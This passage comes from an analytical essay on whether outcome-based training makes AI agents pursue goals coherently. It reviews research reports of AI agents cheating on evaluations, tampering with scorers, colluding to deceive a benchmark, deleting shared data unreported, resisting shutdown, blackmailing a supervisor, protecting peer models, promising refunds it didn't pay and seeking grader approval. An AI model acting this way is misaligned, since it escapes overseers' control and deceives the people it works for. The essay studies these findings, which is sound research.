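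It is less clear how well the figures apply to ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and results are harder to check. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

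In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 80 per cent success. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some of the jobs that employees give to agents may be impossible. If a quarter of them are, even a perfect agent never reaches 80 per cent success, and its measured horizon is zero. Naam discusses this objection, but settling it would require data on how many jobs are impossible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) avoided the problem by testing six models on real tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI can do. None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

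Models are weakest where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design tests for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is roughly what the argument from usefulness implies, since developers can select for consistency only where they can grade results.

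A longer horizon could also come from greater skill at each step, even if the agent works against itself as often as before. METR does choose tasks that are hard to split among several workers. A typical one is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier fixes. Finishing such a task takes what an earlier section called absolute coherence, but it doesn't show how much work the agent wasted. To measure that, researchers would need to count how often agents undo their own work for no good reason.

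### Running a shop

Waste is easier to see in a business because it reduces the bank balance. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so the agent has to keep doing them properly for a very long time.

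Vending-Bench tests whether models can run a simulated vending machine business. The best of the early models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with more than $2,200 on average, well above what a human player made. But every model broke down in some runs. In one, Claude believed its stock had arrived before it had, decided the business had failed, and reported the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Models rarely recovered from such breakdowns, so a single wrong belief about a delivery could ruin a whole run. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when a model's context window filled up, so forgetting probably wasn't the main cause.

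Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over an internal chat system, and the shop lost money. Staff kept talking Claudius into discounts. After someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees and so qualified for the employee discount, it announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it started again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. Around 1 April 2025, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

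Claudius's discounts are a clear case of an agent working against itself. They did not consistently serve some other goal, since Claudius also took steps to abolish them. A preference for pleasing whoever was talking to it would explain each decision, and training on human feedback might well produce that preference. But the preference is about conversations, and a shop owner would want to train it out.

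In a second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Adding a second AI agent as manager helped less. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for generous treatment of customers as it refused. A good part of the improvement therefore came from the process around the model rather than the model's own consistency.

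Andon Labs has since released a harder version of the simulation, which lasts a full year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, partly by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make around $63,000. An agent that makes a profit all year has got past the early breakdowns, but this one still made far less than that estimate. Some of the shortfall may come from weak bargaining rather than inconsistency, and the final balance isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

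### Proofs from a single prompt

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

People chose the problems, and a typical run began with one prompt and ended with a manuscript or a failure. The model did not have to remember the other problems or have goals that lasted from one run to the next. The whole exercise wouldn't count as one long task under METR's definition, which treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Important discoveries can therefore come from bounded runs, much as Drexler proposed, and demand for discoveries doesn't by itself force anyone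 to build an agent with plans that last for years.

Within a run, the model still has to be very consistent. A proof of 500 steps, each correct with probability 99.9 per cent, is sound only about 61 per cent of the time unless the model finds and repairs its errors. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model also has to abandon failed approaches without quietly changing the statement it is trying to prove. It pursues a result through many obstacles, but that result is a written proof, and the model stops pursuing it when the run ends.

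The low success rate mattered little because a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a wrong proof does little harm if somebody catches it. If every attempt at a problem had an independent 9 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since the model will fail at some problems every time, but repetition helps where its results vary between attempts. A shop owner can't repeat the same month 25 times and keep the best result, and a medical project can't work this way either if it has to treat patients and wait to see how they respond. Mathematics shows that a large result doesn't need a long-lived agent, but it is an unusually favourable case because the question is clear and the system doesn't need to act on the world before the answer is ready.

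### Errors that vary from run to run

Repetition works only if an agent fails in different ways on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They divided a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. They then defined

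incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, so its total error is 0.04 and its incoherence is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. The second model is three times as incoherent on this measure, although its variance is less than a third of the first model's.

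The measure also gives odd results on coding tasks, where Hägele and colleagues compared each program's test results with a perfect score. If a model passes a given test in a share p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by their sum, 1 − p, gives an incoherence of p. A model that passes the test nine times in ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that always fails it has an incoherence of 0.

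Across many tasks, incoherence depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has an incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.5. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed a third of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If it passed those tasks half the time, its incoherence would be about 0.17. Most of its failures in this range were on tasks it never passed.

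Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probabilities a model gave each answer.

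On every kind of task, incoherence rose as models reasoned at greater length or took more actions. This could simply mean that harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, even though both halves were about equally accurate.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as the models got larger, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Making the networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective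 sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several answers lowered incoherence, as theory predicts. An average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer and 1/E of the variance, so averaging three answers from the better model above would cut its incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one before trying again.

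Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They add that it remains a problem if developers train a system to pursue a badly chosen goal. This view of AI failures goes back to a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior author of the paper, in which people tended to rate more intelligent animals, machines and organisations as less coherent.

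### Disputes over the measure

The paper drew criticism at once, much of it about the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model rarely makes mistakes, but its incoherence is almost 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. A commenter added that choosing at random is the best strategy in many games, as with some poker bluffs, and that the measure might record this as noise.

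One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher added that the paper hadn't studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run fit together. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence". This concession matters for the argument from usefulness because a coding agent might rewrite a module in one run and patch it in another, yet stick to its plan perfectly each time. The measure would still record the variation between the runs.

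Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper but defended the research. He thought any unwanted goal that RobertM's hypothetical model pursued would differ between copies and over time, which would make it safer than a model whose errors came mostly from bias. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance.

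If he is right, the paper and the argument from usefulness are compatible. Users benefit when total error falls from 0.40 to 0.04, and the argument implies that developers will select for this. It does not imply anything about whether the remaining 0.04 comes from repeated or scattered mistakes.

The two sides also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM thinks larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons show incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those two is the survey, which measured opinions about coherence, and the other is the experiment with small networks. RobertM objects that the networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong aim, so it reveals little about an AI that could do the right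 thing but does something else.

A commenter who defended the paper gave a better reason to care about the ratio. Many accounts of AI risk suppose that a system's general competence will grow faster than its tendency to pursue the right goal. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would pursue the wrong goal competently. Scattered failures in capable models would therefore be evidence against that supposition. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the tests would reveal a wrong goal. RobertM worries about a schemer that behaves well while anyone is measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but it has no reason to do so in a science quiz.

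Splitting the attempts at each question by length is meant to hold difficulty constant, but another critic suggested that for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer plausible. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The critic doesn't dispute the correlation between length and incoherence, which Sohl-Dickstein calls extremely robust, but does dispute what it shows about the models.

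The paper's own results give the critic some support. If longer reasoning made models inconsistent, raising their reasoning budgets should make them more so. When Hägele and colleagues did this, incoherence instead fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that a model is struggling with the task, while a larger budget gives it more chances to notice and correct mistakes. The correlation between longer reasoning and incoherence is still useful to anyone who wants to give an agent a month's work, because such jobs are usually hard as well as long. But it gives no reason to think that working for longer in itself makes agents less consistent.

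## Whether training for task success spreads beyond the task

The longer an agent can pursue a goal, the more the limits of that goal matter. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a faulty program pass its tests by Friday without changing the tests. The agent might change a test anyway, ignore a message on Wednesday telling it to stop, or finish the job and then try to ensure that the company still uses it next year.

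These are examples of using forbidden means, resisting interruption and pursuing an aim that outlasts the run. An agent could do some of these things without the rest, though people often treat evidence of one as evidence of the others. An agent that cares only about passing the tests on Friday has a reason to change a test and to ignore the message, since both make a pass more likely, but it has no reason to care about next year. We would therefore expect cheating and resistance to interruption from a system that pursues results single-mindedly, even if its aim ends with the task. Steps to secure next year's work would show that it wants something beyond the task.

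### Forbidden means

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security startup launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, a user wants more free space in storage that several teams share. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

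| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the ranking near the top is uncertain, but the whole interval is far from Grok 4.7's result.

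This spread counts against the idea that training on results inevitably teaches a model to use any means that work. Every leading developer trains on results, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Cheating doesn't simply increase with ability either, since some of the most capable models in the table cheat least, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for the later Opus 5.5. The differences probably come from developers' choices, such as how quickly they fix a training task after a model finds a loophole in it. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove tasks that encourage misbehaviour, though it also warned that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models advance.

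Even a low rate of cheating can matter over many jobs. An agent with a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each of 100 jobs has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. This assumes that the jobs offer the same temptations as the scenarios and that the chances are independent.

Gray Swan also tests only models that developers release, so the table leaves out any that do badly enough in a developer's own tests to be withheld. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted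 outside its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

A model that got better at finishing work alone and worse at staying within the assigned task would fit the argument from usefulness well, but one case can't show that the improvement caused the misconduct. OpenAI also gave up a launch because of how the model behaved, which shows that it doesn't select for results alone. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. Training on results may therefore produce more cheating than users see, because developers hold back or retrain some of the worst models.

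Some apparent cheating may only reflect unclear rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity problems under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the problems on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some models looked up published solutions online. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

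Most of the cheating therefore disappeared once the rules were explicit, and only the cheating that remained clearly involved forbidden means. But four models cheated more under the strict instructions. Across the models, cheating also shifted from web searches towards the computer system that ran the test. If an agent still pursues the result as strongly as before, a rule against one shortcut does little to prevent it from taking others.

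Misunderstanding can't explain every case of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also looked for cheating in its evaluations, without prompting any model to cheat. It counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the evaluation's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before taking them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. UK AISI used another AI model to find the cheating, and treats its figures as minimums because that model may have missed some. It also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since more capable models may find more damaging methods.

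The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much damage agents can do in pursuit of a test score. The OpenAI agents behind it were taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. As far as this account goes, the agents were pursuing a better score on that benchmark and needed no further aim to go far outside the task, although cooperation on that scale may look like a plan that outlasted any single run.

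### Interruption

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the experiment in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually got around a shutdown and went on solving maths problems. Their resistance alone doesn't show whether the models were trying to protect themselves or finish the task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes the experiments in which clearer instructions ended the resistance. These experiments also help separate the two explanations. The researchers ran their version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it responded to the shutdown message by immediately asking for the next problem.

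With no advance warning about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. That sounds worse than it was, because the DeepMind rule also counted pausing to save work or trying to hand in answers early as resistance, while Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. When the instructions warned Gemini that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the rate rose to 84 per cent. With the clearer instructions it reached 100 per cent, and it stayed there even when the researchers told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

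Gemini's written reasoning supports the view that it was trying to finish its work. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Researchers may not be able to rely on such evidence for much longer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

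The DeepMind researchers also moved the shutdown to after the model had handed in its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. This control is the part of the study that bears most on the argument from usefulness. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it, whereas one that wanted to finish the problems would no longer have a reason to.

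Other results are mixed. Palisade's own clearer instructions worked less well, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed this in their version of the test. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication in which o4-mini acknowledged the warning, stopped work and did not try to interfere. This supports the DeepMind reading for one model. All these systems date from 2025, and developers have since trained agents for much longer tasks.

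A commenter on the DeepMind study accepted its data but not its explanation. The commenter thought the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. An instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop a model from finding other unwelcome steps toward its goal, such as reporting its user to the authorities, and nobody can list all such steps in a prompt. Kouremetis's experiment, in which cheating moved elsewhere, gives this argument some support.

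One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow case, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task. In the general case, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow case, together with instruction following, explained everything in the experiment. The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning was exactly the worry, because more thorough reasoning would lead a model to conclude that it applies to a great many tasks.

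Both views seem partly right. The experiment gives no good evidence of a lasting wish to survive, but a system without one can still be hard to stop if every task gives it a new reason to avoid stopping. This problem is more serious for longer tasks. A list of maths problems takes only minutes, while an agent that manages a building project for two years, and cares only about that project, has reason throughout to worry about its budget, its access to computers and the people who could switch it off.

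Thorstad also discusses a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Using forbidden means to resist interruption in this way is more alarming than bypassing a shutdown script, but the test alone doesn't show what the model would have used the extra time for. Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows they would resist when continuing would lead to catastrophe. The maths problems, for example, involved no significant harm.

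### Aims that outlast the run

To show that a model has an aim that outlasts the run, researchers have to rule out simpler explanations. A model that acts to protect its future may have misread its instructions, or it may believe that its user wants it to act that way. Researchers can check for this through ablation, changing or removing parts of a test to see what the behaviour depends on.

Meinke, Schoen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did it with o3 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They varied the tests to see whether instruction following or confusion could explain the models' behavior. One of the researchers later wrote that neither was enough, and that the explanation had to include preferences about what happens after the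 run. That researcher had also run tests in which models gave up reward within a run.

That last result is especially relevant because an agent that cares only about its present task shouldn't give something up now for a later benefit. Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to showing an aim that outlasts a run. But researchers chose the situations to bring out such preferences, so the results show that a model can have them, not how often they affect ordinary work. Ablation also rules out only the alternative explanations that researchers thought to test.

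By contrast, the writer who doubted that capable minds become coherent observed that current models don't try to get more tasks. The writer added that, with a few exceptions such as Claude 3 Opus, they care very little about anything outside their instructions, and that this is also why people find them useful.

The two observations are compatible. A nurse may fight to keep her job without ever asking for extra shifts, and a model might similarly protect its ability to act later without seeking out more tasks. The writer's observation does count against models having a general aim of completing tasks, which is perhaps the lasting aim that training on task success would most naturally produce. The observation is an impression from ordinary use, but researchers could test it by letting an agent finish its job with an hour of computing time to spare, showing it a list of jobs that nobody has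 assigned, and counting how often it starts one.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes a different aim that no user assigned. Every model in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model, even when this overrode what the user wanted. Some made deliberate errors, and some disabled a shutdown process. The aim extends beyond the task to what happens to the other model afterwards. But training for task success is an unlikely source, because no coding test or profit target rewards a model for protecting another one. The models may have learned the aim from human writing about loyalty, or from training to care about others. If so, the finding is a reason to worry about models' aims, but it offers little support to the argument from usefulness.

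### What carries over to new situations

None of these experiments shows that training on results produced a lasting aim. Whether such training could produce one depends on how models generalise, meaning how they apply what they have learned to new situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and its training scores didn't reveal the difference.

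Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that makes the problem look severe. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. The agent then faces a new choice between shutting down and moving to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurring states produces another function that fits the training equally well. This new function favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to rewards in the distant future. As a result, at most about half of the possible functions favour shutdown when there is one recurring state, and at most about a tenth do when there are nine.

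Thorstad objects that current models don't learn in this way. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will usually leave it alone, because they know what stealing is. Models also learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that models will learn the right concepts. A model could learn a general concept of what graders reward as easily as a general concept of theft.

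Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for exactly that. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code while the developer prefers another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are the other way round. The researchers then asked both copies to write programs and calculated

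grader gap = (first copy's use of the style) − (second copy's use of the style).

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent. The grader gap is 40 points, so the model tends to follow the grader over the developer. If it followed the developer to the same degree, the gap would be −40, and if neither affected it, the gap would be 0. The second copy is necessary because merely reading about a style might make a model use it more, an effect that would appear in both copies and cancel out.

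The grader gap tended to widen as training went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents left out the grader and instead put users, developers and a fictional European law in conflict with one another. The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat. On one coding style, that model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

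The tendency also reached beyond coding style. In one honesty test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early one. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a late version answered 4 after seeing a stray note suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

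This is fairly direct evidence that something spreads during training on results, but it was attention to the grader rather than a preference for any particular result, such as working code. The experiment doesn't show whether that attention serves an aim that outlasts the run, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count models that want approval for its own sake together with models that seek it to protect some other goal.

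A model that learns to cheat on a task can also start to misbehave in other ways. In an Anthropic experiment that The Decoder describes, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. This may be because a model that keeps breaking clear rules comes to treat rule-breaking as part of its character, while a model that is allowed to use a shortcut learns only the shortcut.

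Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (2026), suggests that how well such training generalizes depends largely on the kind of training. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on that test but no better on separate audits.

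If practice on one kind of dilemma improves behaviour only on that kind, then the aims models learn from task success might likewise be narrow. For example, a model trained to fix bugs might care about passing tests only when it writes code. Such an aim would be a kludge in the sense used in the behavioural selection model, and it would suit users well enough.

But developers train models on results in many different fields, and this variety could make some aims spread while others stay narrow. A bug fix, a proof and a profitable month have little in common as states of the world, so a model has no obvious reason to acquire a single preference that covers them all. Something checks the result in each case, though, and a model that learns to satisfy whatever is checking its work can use that lesson on every task. Aims such as working code or high profits would therefore stay narrow, but the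 aim of satisfying a grader, which also grew in the o3 experiment, would probably spread much more.

Some recent models rarely cheat, which suggests that developers have had some success in training this tendency away. But Højmark and colleagues warn that well-motivated and reward-seeking models can behave identically when they are being graded. Punishing misbehaviour may then change only what the model believes the grader rewards. Their versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the grader gap such training would remove. Measuring the gap in one model before and after safety training would help to show whether the model cheats less because its motives have improved or because it has learned what testers look for.
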